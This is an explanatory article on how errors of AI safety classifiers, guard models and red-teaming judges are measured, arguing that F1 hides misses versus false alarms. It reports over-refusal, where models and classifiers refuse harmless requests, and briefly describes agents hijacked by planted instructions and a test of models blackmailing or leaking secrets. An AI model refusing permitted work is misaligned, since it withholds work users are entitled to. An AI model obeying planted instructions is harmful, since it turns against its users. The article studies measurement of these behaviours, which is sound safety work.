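# Reporting every kind of error in AI safety classifiers, with the behaviour and models each result covers

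## Safety classifiers and the four outcomes they can produce

A safety classifier labels an item as safe or unsafe. The item can be a request that a user types into a chatbot, the chatbot's reply, or a log of what an AI agent did. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as mail clients, payment services and web browsers. Developers use the labels to decide what to block, and researchers use them to count how often a model behaves badly. Classifiers sometimes pass something harmful or flag something harmless. Published results often combine both kinds of error into a single figure, the F1 score, so readers can't tell how often each occurs.

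### Where the labels come from

Guard models screen what goes into or comes out of another AI model. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of guard models that label a user's prompt or a model's response as safe, controversial or unsafe. The controversial label covers content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on whose policy applies, so whoever deploys the guard chooses between a strict mode that counts such content as unsafe and a loose mode that counts it as safe.

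Commercial products routinely run classifiers like these. According to Anthropic's support page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, classifiers check every request and everything else the model reads, including files, web search results and memory, so text the user never typed can trigger one. The system then either blocks the request or passes it to a less capable model. Guards can also check the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for such models, tested 18 guards separately on prompts, reasoning and final responses.

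A judge does the same labelling job, but to measure how often attacks succeed. In red teaming, researchers try to provoke a model into harmful output, and a judge decides which attempts worked. The share that worked is called the attack success rate. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 39 used a named classifier, 35 a language model with a judging prompt, 14 a list of refusal phrases and 13 human annotators, with frequent overlap. The most common classifier was Llama Guard, a guard model that can also be used to screen traffic. Mistakes by a judge don't block anyone, but they do affect the published attack success rate.

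Much of the harm from agents comes from their actions. An attacker can redirect an agent by planting instructions in a web page or email that it reads. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied detectors that look for traces of such a hijack in the record of the agent's tool calls. Some detectors are sets of rules, others are trained models that read the sequence of calls, and others are a second language model that audits the first. In the setting they tested, the detector scores each session after it has finished and an alert sends the session to an analyst, so a correct flag identifies a hijack but does not prevent it. *StepGuard* (2026) instead checks a proposed tool call before the agent executes it.

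Researchers also test how well general-purpose language models recognise risk in stored records. *R-Judge* (2024) introduced a benchmark for this. Each record contains a user's instruction, the agent's actions and the feedback from its environment, and the model under test must classify the record as safe or unsafe. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) used a version with 571 records, 52.7% of them unsafe. The paper distinguishes this verifier role, the only one R-Judge measures, from the agent role, in which the model under test acts and may itself do something harmful.

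### A flag and a refusal are different events

A language model can decline a request without a classifier being involved. To the user, this looks much like a classifier's intervention, and both are called refusals. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a documentation page for software developers, lists them separately. When a classifier intervenes, the response carries a stop reason of "refusal", and when the model itself refuses, the refusal arrives as ordinary text. A developer who counts only stop reasons will therefore miss every refusal by the model itself, and one who searches the text for apologies may miss the classifier's interventions.

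The distinction matters for identifying what caused an error as well as for counting errors. In *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (2026), Bricken, Murag and Grace write that Anthropic tuned that model's classifiers first for robustness, and that benign technical work sometimes triggers them as a result. Retraining the model to be more forthcoming would not prevent those blocks.

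A harm label also cannot replace a refusal label. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) describe a user who asks how to kill a Python process, meaning how to stop a running program. A model might explain how, or it might reply that it cannot give instructions for acts of violence. Both replies are harmless, so a classifier that detects harmful responses labels both safe, and its results don't show the mistaken refusal. When Rao and colleagues treated Llama Guard 2's "safe" label as "refused", it reached an F1 of 64.1 out of 100 for detecting refusals, compared with 90.8 for its intended task of detecting harmful responses. Their own tool gives separate labels for harm in the prompt, harm in the response, and refusal.

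Errors are also harder to count when the classifier itself can refuse to classify. *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of biosecurity screening, asked Claude models to screen biological sequences, some of which encoded toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to engage with 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the benign sequences, and Claude Opus 4.8 with 76.4% and 6.6%. Claude Haiku 4.5 never declined. If an evaluator counts refusals as flags, the models that decline appear to detect many toxins, though nothing establishes that they examined the sequences. If the evaluator drops refusals, the remaining sample is skewed toward benign sequences, because refusals were more common on toxins. The two conventions gave detection rates an order of magnitude apart, so a result is nearly impossible to interpret unless it states which one was used.

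### The confusion matrix

When each item has both a true label and a label from the classifier, there are four possible outcomes, and a table of their counts is called a confusion matrix. "Unsafe" is the positive class here, so a "positive" result means the classifier flagged the item. The example below applies counts from *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) to 1,000 items, of which 100 are unsafe.

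| | Classifier flags the item | Classifier leaves it alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item is unsafe | 80 true positives (TP) | 20 false negatives (FN) | 100 |
| Item is safe | 90 false positives (FP) | 810 true negatives (TN) | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

If the items are requests to a chatbot and the classifier blocks those it flags, it lets through 20 harmful requests and blocks 90 harmless ones. All the usual measures are ratios of these counts.

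| Measure | In words | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | share of all items that are unsafe | (TP + FN) / all items | 0.10 |
| Sensitivity, or recall | share of unsafe items that the classifier flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.80 |
| Specificity | share of safe items that it leaves alone | TN / (TN + FP) | 0.90 |
| False positive rate | share of safe items that it flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.10 |
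| Precision | share of flagged items that are unsafe | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.47 |
| Accuracy | share of all items with the right label | (TP + TN) / all items | 0.89 |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.593 |

The false positive rate is one minus specificity. For unsafe items, the false negative rate, or miss rate, is one minus sensitivity, here 0.20.

The false positive rate, which is the share of safe items that are flagged, is easily confused with the share of flags that are wrong. This classifier flags only 10% of safe items, but 90 of its 170 flags are wrong because safe items outnumber unsafe ones nine to one. Users with harmless requests care about the false positive rate, while analysts who have to read every flagged item care about the share of flags that are wrong.

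Accuracy is a poor summary of a classifier's performance. A rule that labelled every item safe would be right 900 times in 1,000, so its accuracy of 0.90 would beat the classifier's 0.89 even though it caught nothing. This happens in practice. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, reports that the guard model PolyGuard labelled 59.0% of a sample of responses correctly but found only 6.7% of the unsafe ones. Labelling every response safe would have scored 57.6%. F1 avoids this problem by leaving out true negatives. A rule that never flags anything has no true positives, so its F1 is zero. But the 810 harmless items that the classifier handled correctly also add nothing to its F1 of 0.593.

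Classifiers differ considerably in which kind of error they make more often. On *TRACE*, the ShieldGemma guards and Llama Guard 2 had false positive rates well above their miss rates, while an 8-billion-parameter version of PolyGuard had nearly equal rates on prompts, missing 9.58% of the unsafe ones and flagging 9.11% of the safe ones. Judges also differ in this way. Wan and colleagues ran eight of them on identical model outputs, including 1,040 responses that one of the researchers had labelled by hand, 48 of them as successful attacks. Llama Guard 3 missed 3 of the 48 and wrongly counted 20 other responses as successful attacks, while a classifier from the HarmBench test suite missed 21 and wrongly counted 6. Llama Guard 3 therefore had a sensitivity of 0.94 and a precision of 0.69, compared with 0.56 and 0.82 for the HarmBench classifier.

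The rows of the matrix also depend on people's judgment. For *WildGuard*, three annotators labelled each item, and their agreement on whether a response was harmful was 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An "error" in the matrix is a disagreement with a reference label, which may itself be disputable on borderline items.

### What changes with the mix of items

Suppose the same classifier is run on a different 1,000 items, 500 of them unsafe, and its error rates stay the same. It now catches 400 unsafe items and misses 100, and it wrongly flags 50 safe items and correctly passes 450. Sensitivity is still 0.80 and specificity still 0.90. Although the classifier is no better or worse than before, precision rises from 0.47 to 0.89 and F1 from 0.593 to 0.842, while accuracy falls from 0.89 to 0.85.

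Sensitivity uses only the unsafe row of the matrix, and specificity and the false positive rate use only the safe row, so adding items to one row doesn't change the other row's rates. Precision, F1 and accuracy use both rows. Accuracy equals prevalence times sensitivity plus (1 − prevalence) times specificity, so it is closer to the rate for the larger class. Of the 22 measures that Baygin and colleagues derive from the matrix, 11 stay the same when only prevalence changes. One of these is balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.85 for both sets of items.

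Precision and F1 scores from two test sets are comparable only if the sets have the same share of unsafe items. Scores from a benchmark where half the items are unsafe also don't apply to live traffic, where harmful content is usually much rarer and precision much lower.

A classifier's sensitivity and specificity stay fixed as the share of unsafe items changes only if the unsafe items are as hard to detect, and the safe ones as easy to clear, as before. A chatbot for toxicologists will receive more harmless questions about poisons than one for schoolchildren. A classifier that does well on ordinary chat may flag many of those questions, which would lower its specificity regardless of the share of unsafe requests.

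### From a score to a label

Many classifiers first produce a score, such as an estimated probability that the item is unsafe. A separate rule then turns the score into a label by flagging the item if its score is at or above a threshold. In Abbasi and colleagues' notation, an agent's record τ is flagged when f(τ) ≥ θ, where f(τ) is the detector's score and θ is the threshold. A confusion matrix can be computed only after someone chooses θ, because until then the scores have not been turned into labels.

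Lowering the threshold catches more unsafe items but also flags more safe ones. Baygin and colleagues show this effect on 2,000 simulated cases, 200 of them positive. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier caught 82.0% of the positives and wrongly flagged 6.0% of the negatives. Lowering the threshold to 0.28, with the scores unchanged, raised those shares to 95.0% and 19.3%. Each threshold gives one pair of sensitivity and specificity, called an operating point, and a published confusion matrix describes only one operating point.

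Judges that grade harm on a scale also have a threshold, though researchers may not call it one. Wan and colleagues computed the attack success rate at two thresholds for a judge that graded from 1 to 5. The rate was 4.6% when they counted grades of 3 or more as successes and 1.3% when they counted only grades of 5. The choice of threshold matters more when more items score near it. For a second judge, which graded from 0 to 10, changing the threshold hardly affected the rate because the grades clustered at the two ends of the scale.

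Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes work like two thresholds. The largest version has an average F1 of 90.0 across seven English sets of prompts, higher than any other model in the comparison, but that average uses the better mode for each set. Using either mode throughout gives about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of a PolyGuard model. The Qwen Team switches modes because the test sets follow different policies on borderline content. But a company that installs the guard has to choose a mode before it knows what requests it will receive.

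A figure such as "F1 of 0.90" therefore leaves two questions open. The first is which errors a developer or researcher must report, and at what threshold and prevalence, for readers to tell how much harm a classifier lets through and how much harmless use it obstructs. The second is what information must accompany the result before it supports a claim about safety. Wang and colleagues ask researchers to state what a safety score measures, how it is calculated and which models were evaluated. A sensitivity of 0.80, for example, measures how often a classifier detects a particular behaviour in the output of a particular set of models.

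## Why an F1 score can hide poor discrimination

A classifier discriminates between safe and unsafe items if it flags the unsafe ones more often than the safe ones. The wider the gap between those two rates, the better it discriminates. F1 does not measure that gap, so a rule that flags everything can get a fairly high F1, and classifiers that make very different mistakes can get the same score.

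### What the formula leaves out

The formula for F1, 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), has no term for true negatives. In the 1,000-item example, it gives 160/270, or 0.593. If a researcher adds 8,100 safe items to the test and the classifier correctly passes all of them, the 90 false positives come from 9,000 safe items instead of 900. Specificity then rises from 0.90 to 0.99, but F1 stays at 0.593.

Baygin and colleagues hold true positives at 90 and false positives and false negatives at 10 each, then vary the number of true negatives from 0 to 10,000. F1 is 0.900 throughout. When there are no true negatives, the test contains only ten safe items and the classifier has flagged all ten, so a classifier can have an F1 of 0.900 and a specificity of zero.

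F1 does take account of mistakes on safe items. On a fixed test set, correcting a false positive turns it into a true negative and so lowers FP. As Wang and colleagues point out, this raises F1 whenever the classifier has at least one true positive. In the example, correcting one of the 90 false positives raises F1 from 0.593 to 0.595. But F1 does not show how many safe items the false positives came from. Ninety wrongly blocked requests are one in ten if there were 900 harmless requests, and one in a hundred if there were 9,000.

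F1 also merges the two kinds of error. Here are three classifiers run on the original 1,000 items, of which 100 are unsafe.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe items caught (TP) | 64 | 80 | 96 |
| Unsafe items missed (FN) | 36 | 20 | 4 |
| Safe items flagged (FP) | 52 | 90 | 128 |
| Safe items passed (TN) | 848 | 810 | 772 |
| Sensitivity | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
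| Specificity | 0.942 | 0.900 | 0.858 |
| Precision | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| F1 | 0.593 | 0.593 | 0.593 |

Classifier B is the familiar one. All three classifiers have an F1 of exactly 16/27, but A misses nine times as many unsafe items as C, and C flags about two and a half times as many safe items as A. Most people choosing a guard for a chatbot would care about these differences.

The tie follows from the formula for F1, which is 2TP/(TP + FP + 100) here because FN equals 100 − TP. Setting this equal to 16/27 and solving for FP gives FP = 2.375TP − 100, so each additional unsafe item caught offsets 2.375 additional false positives. On any test set, one more catch offsets 2/F1 − 1 more false positives, which is 3 at an F1 of 0.5 and about 1.2 at an F1 of 0.9. F1 therefore implies a relative weighting of misses and false alarms, but that weighting changes with the score, and nobody chose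 it with a particular product in mind.

F1 also depends on which class a researcher calls positive. If "safe" is the positive class in the 1,000-item example, the 810 safe items that the classifier passes are the true positives, and F1 becomes 1,620/1,730, or 0.936, although no label has changed. Baygin and colleagues give a similar table, in which F1 is 0.727 with one class as positive and 0.984 with the other. An F1 above 0.9 may therefore mean only that the larger and easier class was the positive one, so a paper that reports F1 has to name the positive class.

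### The score of a rule that flags everything

The simplest test of whether a score reflects discrimination is to calculate what a classifier would get without looking at the items. Take N items, of which a share π is unsafe, and label all of them unsafe. There are then πN true positives, (1 − π)N false positives and no false negatives. Substituting these into the formula gives

F1 = 2πN / (2πN + (1 − π)N) = 2π / (1 + π).

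A classifier that labels every input positive has an F1 score of 0.18 when the prevalence is 10%, 0.67 when it is 50%, and 0.95 when it is 90%. An F1 of 0.70 would be far above this baseline on the first test set, barely above it on the second, and far below it on the third.

Flagging everything also gives the highest F1 that random guessing can achieve. In *Evaluation*, Powers (2020) rewrites F1 as 2 × recall × π / (q + π), where π is the prevalence of unsafe items and q is the share of all items that the classifier flags. Random flagging catches a share q of the unsafe items, so its F1 is about 2qπ / (q + π), which grows with q and reaches 2π / (1 + π) when q is 1. A coin toss is therefore a weak baseline, because a random guesser can get a higher F1 by flagging more items.

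*What the F-measure doesn't measure* (Powers, 2015) describes software that labels words as nouns or verbs. "Water" is a noun about 90% of the time, and some systems labelled it a noun every time. With "noun" as the positive class, this gives a recall of 100%, a precision of 90% and an F1 of about 0.95, even though the system never detects when "water" is a verb. Powers reports that developers commonly raised their F-scores by replacing statistical methods with guesses like this, so a better system could get a worse score.

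Weighting recall more heavily does not help, because the rule that flags everything has perfect recall. In the general measure, Fβ, the parameter β sets the importance of recall, and F1 is the case where β is 1. The rule's baseline score is (1 + β²)π / (1 + β²π), where π is the prevalence, and it rises with β. At a prevalence of 52.7%, the baseline is 0.69 for F1 and 0.85 for F2.

R-Judge, the benchmark of stored agent records, has a prevalence of 52.7%. The original paper, *R-Judge*, ranked 11 language models by F1 and compared them with a random rule that flags half of the records. On the paper's scale of 0 to 100, the random rule scored 51.32 and the best model, GPT-4o, scored 74.45. Flagging every record would have scored 69.0, higher than every model except GPT-4o. The next best model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, scored 61.01.

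*R-Judge* also published recall and specificity for the two parts of the benchmark, which show that a model can have an F1 in the sixties without distinguishing unsafe records from safe ones. On the 414 records about attacks planted in an agent's environment, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model had an F1 of 63.0 while flagging 91.5% of the unsafe records and 92.5% of the safe ones. Llama 3 scored only 2.7 points higher on the same records, at 65.7, but it flagged 66.5% of the unsafe records and 33.6% of the safe ones.

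F1 can also hide differences between prompts. Adding two worked examples to GPT-4o's prompt barely changed its F1 on the full benchmark, from 74.45 to 74.19, but recall fell from 85.0% to 76.7% and specificity rose from 51.7% to 66.5%. With the examples, the model missed 25 more unsafe records and wrongly flagged 40 fewer safe ones.

### The constant baseline against current practice

In July 2026 Wang and colleagues published an audit that tested newer models for the same weakness, as part of a wider study of how developers use agent-safety scores. A developer choosing a model for an agent may look at a single benchmark score, so they examined whether one score can stand in for another. They ran four benchmarks, using each benchmark's official code and scoring rules, on up to 22 models from nine developers, all released in 2024 or 2025. Besides R-Judge, the benchmarks were InjecAgent and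 AgentDojo, which test whether a model acting as an agent follows instructions planted by an attacker, and AgentHarm, which tests how much of a harmful task it completes. The benchmarks ranked the models differently, which is unsurprising because they measure different behaviour.

The researchers also tested the models' general knowledge under a single protocol, using 500 questions from MMLU, which covers school and professional subjects, and the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, which covers graduate-level science. They compared rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is +1 when two measures rank the models in the same order, −1 when the orders are reversed, and near 0 when they are unrelated. They ran each model only once on each benchmark, so the results do not show how much scores vary between runs.

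Wang and colleagues used the current release of R-Judge, which has 301 unsafe and 270 benign records. Flagging every record gives an F1 score of 602/872, or 0.690. Of the 21 models that produced enough valid verdicts to score, five fell below this, with F1 scores between 0.30 and 0.57. The table shows some of the 21. The sensitivities, and the F1 scores marked "about", are calculated from the published specificity and balanced accuracy, so they have some rounding error.

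| Model or rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| o3-mini | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.702 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.52 | about 0.70 |
| Always "unsafe" | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.690 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.51 | about 0.57 |

OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest specificity in the audit, wrongly flagging only 3% of the benign records. But it missed nearly half of the unsafe records, so its F1 was just 0.012 above the constant baseline. Llama-3.1-8B got about the same F1 even though it flagged 96% of the benign records. A developer who looked only at F1 would think the two models were interchangeable, although Llama-3.1-8B would raise an alarm over almost everything an agent did.

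Wang and colleagues describe all five models below the baseline as discriminating between safe and unsafe records, but some do so more clearly than others. Of these, Claude-3-Haiku has a balanced accuracy of 0.51, barely above the 0.50 that any constant rule gets, while GPT-4.1-nano and Mistral-Nemo reach 0.59 and 0.63. The result is strong evidence against using F1 alone to measure discrimination, because it rests on arithmetic and would hold on any rerun with the same records. It does not establish that the five models are good at the task.

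The choice of metric also affects what R-Judge appears to measure. Across 20 models, F1 had a rank correlation of +0.76 with MMLU and +0.62 with GPQA, compared with +0.71 and +0.49 for balanced accuracy and only +0.16 and +0.07 for specificity. Models that score higher on these knowledge tests therefore tend to rank higher on R-Judge by F1, but they are hardly any better at not flagging benign records. The researchers attribute the difference to the fact that F1 and balanced accuracy both include the share of unsafe records that a model catches, while specificity doesn't. The contrast held when they removed any one developer's models, but with so few models, it may not hold for others.

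Safety on R-Judge appears to come with general ability when it is measured by F1, but not when it is measured by specificity. Wang and colleagues also compared R-Judge with a separate test of whether models avoid blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios, adjusting for the knowledge tests. The correlation was +0.41 using specificity and −0.46 using recall. Neither figure was statistically significant, so the relation is unknown, but a paper with only one of the metrics would have led readers to think it was positive or negative.

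### The case for leaving out true negatives

F1 comes from information retrieval, the study of systems that search for documents. According to Powers, C.J. van Rijsbergen described the idea behind it in a 1974 paper and a 1979 textbook, using a measure E that equals one minus F. Two series of research competitions, the Message Understanding Conference and the Text Retrieval Conference, then made F popular. Van Rijsbergen knew of methods that corrected for chance, but judged that they weren't worth the extra complexity for document search.

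Omitting true negatives is an advantage when evaluating search engines. If 50 pages in an archive of a million are relevant to a query, one search engine might return 60 pages, including 40 of the relevant ones, while another returns 1,000, including the same 40. Both would then have a specificity above 0.999, because both leave out almost all of the irrelevant pages. F1 would be 0.73 for the first engine and 0.08 for the second, which is much closer to a user's experience of reading the results. A search engine should not score better because the archive contains more irrelevant pages, and Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024) defend F1 on these grounds in *Selecting a Classification Performance Measure*. In reply to Powers's complaint that F1 neglects negative cases, they call this a property of the measure that may or may not suit a given purpose.

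The defence applies to some safety work. When an analyst reads only the agent sessions that a detector flags, precision and recall describe the workload and what the detector misses. The same defence also exposes a weakness in specificity. The 8,100 safe items added to the example earlier might all have been questions about the weather, and a developer could pad a test set with such questions to raise specificity to 0.99 without changing F1.

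When a guard blocks what it flags, a true negative means that someone asked for something harmless and got it. Developers also need to know how many requests in a test set are harmless and what share of those the guard blocks. Results should therefore include the safe items, and the problem of padding can be addressed by describing those items and choosing difficult ones.

*R-Judge* chose F1 for its leaderboard by analogy with information retrieval, but the analogy is poor. An archive has countless irrelevant pages. The benchmark's safe records are all counted and labelled, they make up nearly half of the total, and the researchers picked cases in which an agent could have caused a safety problem but did not. Hand and colleagues themselves warn against using a measure designed for one application in another without checking that it fits, and they give the F-measure as an example. Powers accepts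 that F1 is "not unreasonable" for someone interested in only one class. Powers and Hand's group disagree about F1 in general much more than they would about using it for a guard model, where both classes matter.

A second, more technical defence of F1 is that true negatives are not really missing, because precision and recall determine them when the test set's totals are known. The 1,000-item example has 100 unsafe and 900 safe items, so a recall of 0.80 means 80 true positives. A precision of 0.47 means those 80 are 47% of the flagged items, so the classifier flagged 170 items, 90 of them wrongly. The other 810 safe items are the true negatives.

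Powers replies that the number of flags cannot be calculated from precision when there are no true positives. Suppose one classifier flags ten safe items and no unsafe ones, and another flags all 900 safe items and no unsafe ones. Recall, precision and F1 are zero for both. The calculation would divide zero true positives by a precision of zero, which is undefined. The two classifiers therefore get the same scores, even though the second blocks every harmless request.

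The calculation is also unreliable when there are few true positives. With one true positive and a precision that rounds to 0.01, the classifier may have flagged anywhere from 67 to 200 items. With 80 true positives and a precision that rounds to 0.47, the range is only 169 to 172. The published ratios are therefore least informative about the false alarms of detectors that catch very little, which are the false alarms that most need explaining.

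Even where the recovery works, it needs recall and precision separately, along with both class totals. Hand and colleagues explain that once the totals are fixed, a confusion matrix still has two free quantities, such as the number of unsafe items caught and the number of safe items flagged. F1 is a single number, so it can't determine both, which is why classifiers A, B and C could share an F1 of 0.593 on the same items. If a paper gives the totals, recall and precision, and there are enough true positives, readers can work out the whole matrix, so the defence is a good one. It fails for a leaderboard that prints only F1.

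### Averaging F1 over several test sets

Guard comparisons often average F1 over several test sets. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* is a current example. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, made the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, which develops several of the guards tested. Artificial Analysis describes its analysis as independent. Every guard classified the same 7,232 prompts from three public test sets, and each guard's headline score is the unweighted average of its three F1 scores.

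The sets differ greatly in how much of their content is unsafe. ToxicChat contains real prompts that users typed into a public chatbot, about 7% of them toxic. XSTest has 450 handwritten prompts, of which 200 (44%) are unsafe and 250 are safe but use words common in unsafe prompts. Flagging every prompt would score 0.13 on ToxicChat and 0.62 on XSTest, by the formula for the constant baseline. An F1 of 0.60 therefore indicates substantial discrimination on ToxicChat, but on XSTest it is worse than flagging every prompt. Averaging the two scores combines numbers that are not on a common scale.

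A guard with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 on both sets would have an F1 of 0.51 on ToxicChat and 0.83 on XSTest. If its developer halved the false positive rate, from 10% to 5%, without changing sensitivity, F1 would rise by about 0.14 on ToxicChat but only 0.03 on XSTest. The average would therefore barely reflect the large improvement on XSTest, even though that set was designed to reveal over-refusal.

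Artificial Analysis gave each set equal weight to keep ToxicChat, with 5,083 prompts, from dominating the result. This choice is defensible, but it makes the 450 prompts in XSTest count as much as ToxicChat's 5,083. Pooling all the prompts would also be arbitrary, because neither weighting matches the traffic of any particular product.

Artificial Analysis publishes recall and specificity alongside the average F1 score, and lets readers view them for each set. It explains that F1 doesn't show whether a guard's errors are misses or wrongly blocked prompts, and that the right balance depends on the product, with recall mattering more for something like child safety. The separate rates are more useful than the average for choosing a guard, because when two guards have similar average F1 scores, the rates show which would let more harm through and which would annoy more users.

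### Other single-number measures

Several proposed replacements for F1 use all four cells of the confusion matrix. One is balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Another is Youden's J, which Powers calls informedness, defined as sensitivity plus specificity minus one. J therefore equals sensitivity minus the false positive rate, which is the share of unsafe items a classifier flags minus the share of safe items it flags. Because J is also twice the balanced accuracy minus one, the two measures always rank classifiers in the same order.

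Balanced accuracy and Youden's J fix the main faults of F1. A classifier that always gives the same label has a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and a J of 0, whatever the prevalence. Neither score changes if the positive and negative classes are swapped, or if only the prevalence changes.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give a further reason to use J when choosing a judge for an evaluation. Suppose a share x of a model's outputs is really unsafe. The judge correctly flags some of those and wrongly flags some of the others, so the share it reports is

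sensitivity × x + false positive rate × (1 − x).

If a judge makes errors at the same rates on two models, the difference between their reported shares of unsafe outputs is J times the true difference. For example, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.10 has a J of 0.70. It would report 17% for a model whose outputs are unsafe 10% of the time and 24% for one whose outputs are unsafe 20% of the time, so a true difference of ten points would appear as seven. A judge with a J near zero would report almost no difference between the models, however high its F1.

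The choice of metric can change which judge scores higher. Collot and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, compare two judges on 1,000 labelled examples, 8.3% of them violations. One judge has a recall of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.85, and the other has 0.57 and 0.92. The judge with higher recall has the higher balanced accuracy (0.81 versus 0.75) but the lower F1 (0.45 versus 0.47). The researchers also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy identified the judge that best ranked a set of models in 75.2% of cases, compared with 61.7% for F1. However, they drew each judge's recall and false positive rate at random between 0 and 1, which makes about half of the simulated judges worse than chance. Real candidates are seldom that bad, so balanced accuracy's advantage may be smaller in practice.

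The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, is the ordinary correlation between the true labels and the classifier's labels when both take the values 0 and 1:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

Powers shows that the absolute value of MCC is the geometric mean of J and markedness, which is precision plus the share of passed items that are really safe, minus one. MCC is therefore high only if the classifier correctly labels most items in each class and most of its labels of each kind are correct. Like J, MCC stays the same when the classes are swapped. In the table from Baygin and colleagues, swapping the classes changed F1 from 0.727 to 0.984 but left MCC at 0.715.

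Here are the same measures for the three classifiers with equal F1 and for the rule that flags everything.

| | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Youden's J | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: catches 64, wrongly flags 52 | 0.593 | 0.791 | 0.582 | 0.545 |
| B: catches 80, wrongly flags 90 | 0.593 | 0.850 | 0.700 | 0.559 |
| C: catches 96, wrongly flags 128 | 0.593 | 0.909 | 0.818 | 0.588 |
| Always "unsafe" | 0.182 | 0.500 | 0 | undefined |

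MCC is nearly the same for all three, even though one misses 36 unsafe items and another misses 4. It also changes with prevalence. Baygin and colleagues hold sensitivity at 0.80 and specificity at 0.90 and find that MCC falls from 0.704 when half the items are unsafe to 0.074 when one in a thousand is. MCC scores from test sets with different proportions of unsafe items are therefore no more comparable than F1 scores. For a rule that gives every item the same label, the MCC formula divides by zero, so anyone including such a rule on a leaderboard must decide what to report for it.

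Balanced accuracy does separate the classifiers, and gives C a clearly higher score, because it weights the two classes equally regardless of their size. With 100 unsafe and 900 safe items, catching one more unsafe item raises balanced accuracy as much as nine more false positives lower it. If only one item in a hundred were unsafe, one more catch would offset 99 false positives. A developer may or may not agree with this trade-off, but as with F1, it comes from the test set and not from anything known about the harm or the users.

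Balanced accuracy also doesn't show which error rate is higher. A sensitivity of 0.95 with a specificity of 0.75 gives 0.85, and so does the reverse. On the 1,000 items, the first combination misses 5 unsafe items and wrongly flags 225 safe ones, while the second misses 25 and wrongly flags 45. Balanced accuracy also doesn't show how many flags are wrong. In another example from Collot and colleagues, with 200 violations among 1,000 items, one judge finds 50 violations and raises 20 false alarms, while the other finds 40 and raises none. The researchers rate the first judge higher because its balanced accuracy is 0.61, against 0.60 for the second. That may be right for comparing models, but someone who suspends a user's account after every flag would choose the judge with no false alarms.

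Collot and colleagues argue for a single number because a team choosing between a judge with higher sensitivity and one with higher specificity needs a rule. The team does need one, but a single score makes this trade-off using weights that most readers will never see. The team can instead publish both rates, state how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one miss, and choose on that basis. Readers with different priorities can then choose differently. Collot and colleagues also recommend checking the confusion matrix and the error rates for each class alongside balanced accuracy, and note that safety teams may put very high recall first.

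## How over-refusal is measured

Specificity, the share of safe items that a classifier does not flag, captures only part of over-refusal in a deployed system, because harmless requests can also fail at other points in the system. The measured rate also depends heavily on which harmless requests the researchers test. Published over-refusal rates differ in which parts of the system they cover and which requests they use, so readers can seldom compare them directly.

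### Where a harmless request can fail

Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot to explain a patient's blood test. An input classifier may flag the question, the model may decline to answer, or an output classifier may stop the answer partway. A flagged question may also go to a weaker model, whose answer may be worse.

Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes how this works on the company's most capable public models. In Anthropic's apps, the system normally reruns a blocked request on an Opus model, which has its own safeguards and may block it too. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back, which can trigger another block because the original request is still in the conversation. Developers using Anthropic's API get no answer unless they have set up a fallback, so a false positive that gives an app user a slightly weaker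 answer can break a developer's software.

Studies differ in which of these failures they count. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards around an open language model. They counted every harmless prompt that got no answer, because users don't care whether a filter or the model was responsible. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, sent biology research questions to 19 models and counted the models' own refusals and blocks by the providers' filters together. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, trained a model to refuse political manipulation and counted only refusals in the text of its replies.

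Other published rates count labels, whether or not anyone was denied an answer. In *TRACE* and *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark by Hu, a false positive is a wrong label on a stored item. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that Anthropic built to stop people from extracting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The abstract gives a "refusal rate" of 0.05% on production traffic. The introduction calls the same figure a flag rate and attributes it to a shadow deployment, in which a classifier labels real traffic without acting on the labels. The figure excludes refusals by the model itself.

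Small differences in how refusal is defined can also change the measured refusal rate. *RefusalBench* defines refusals in its methods section as direct refusals and replies with no relevant content. Its results tables instead count direct and indirect refusals, where an indirect refusal deflects the question or answers a narrower one. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini on the riskiest prompts in the main test, the rate is 31.0% under the first definition and 42.1% under the second.

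### Three kinds of harmless test item

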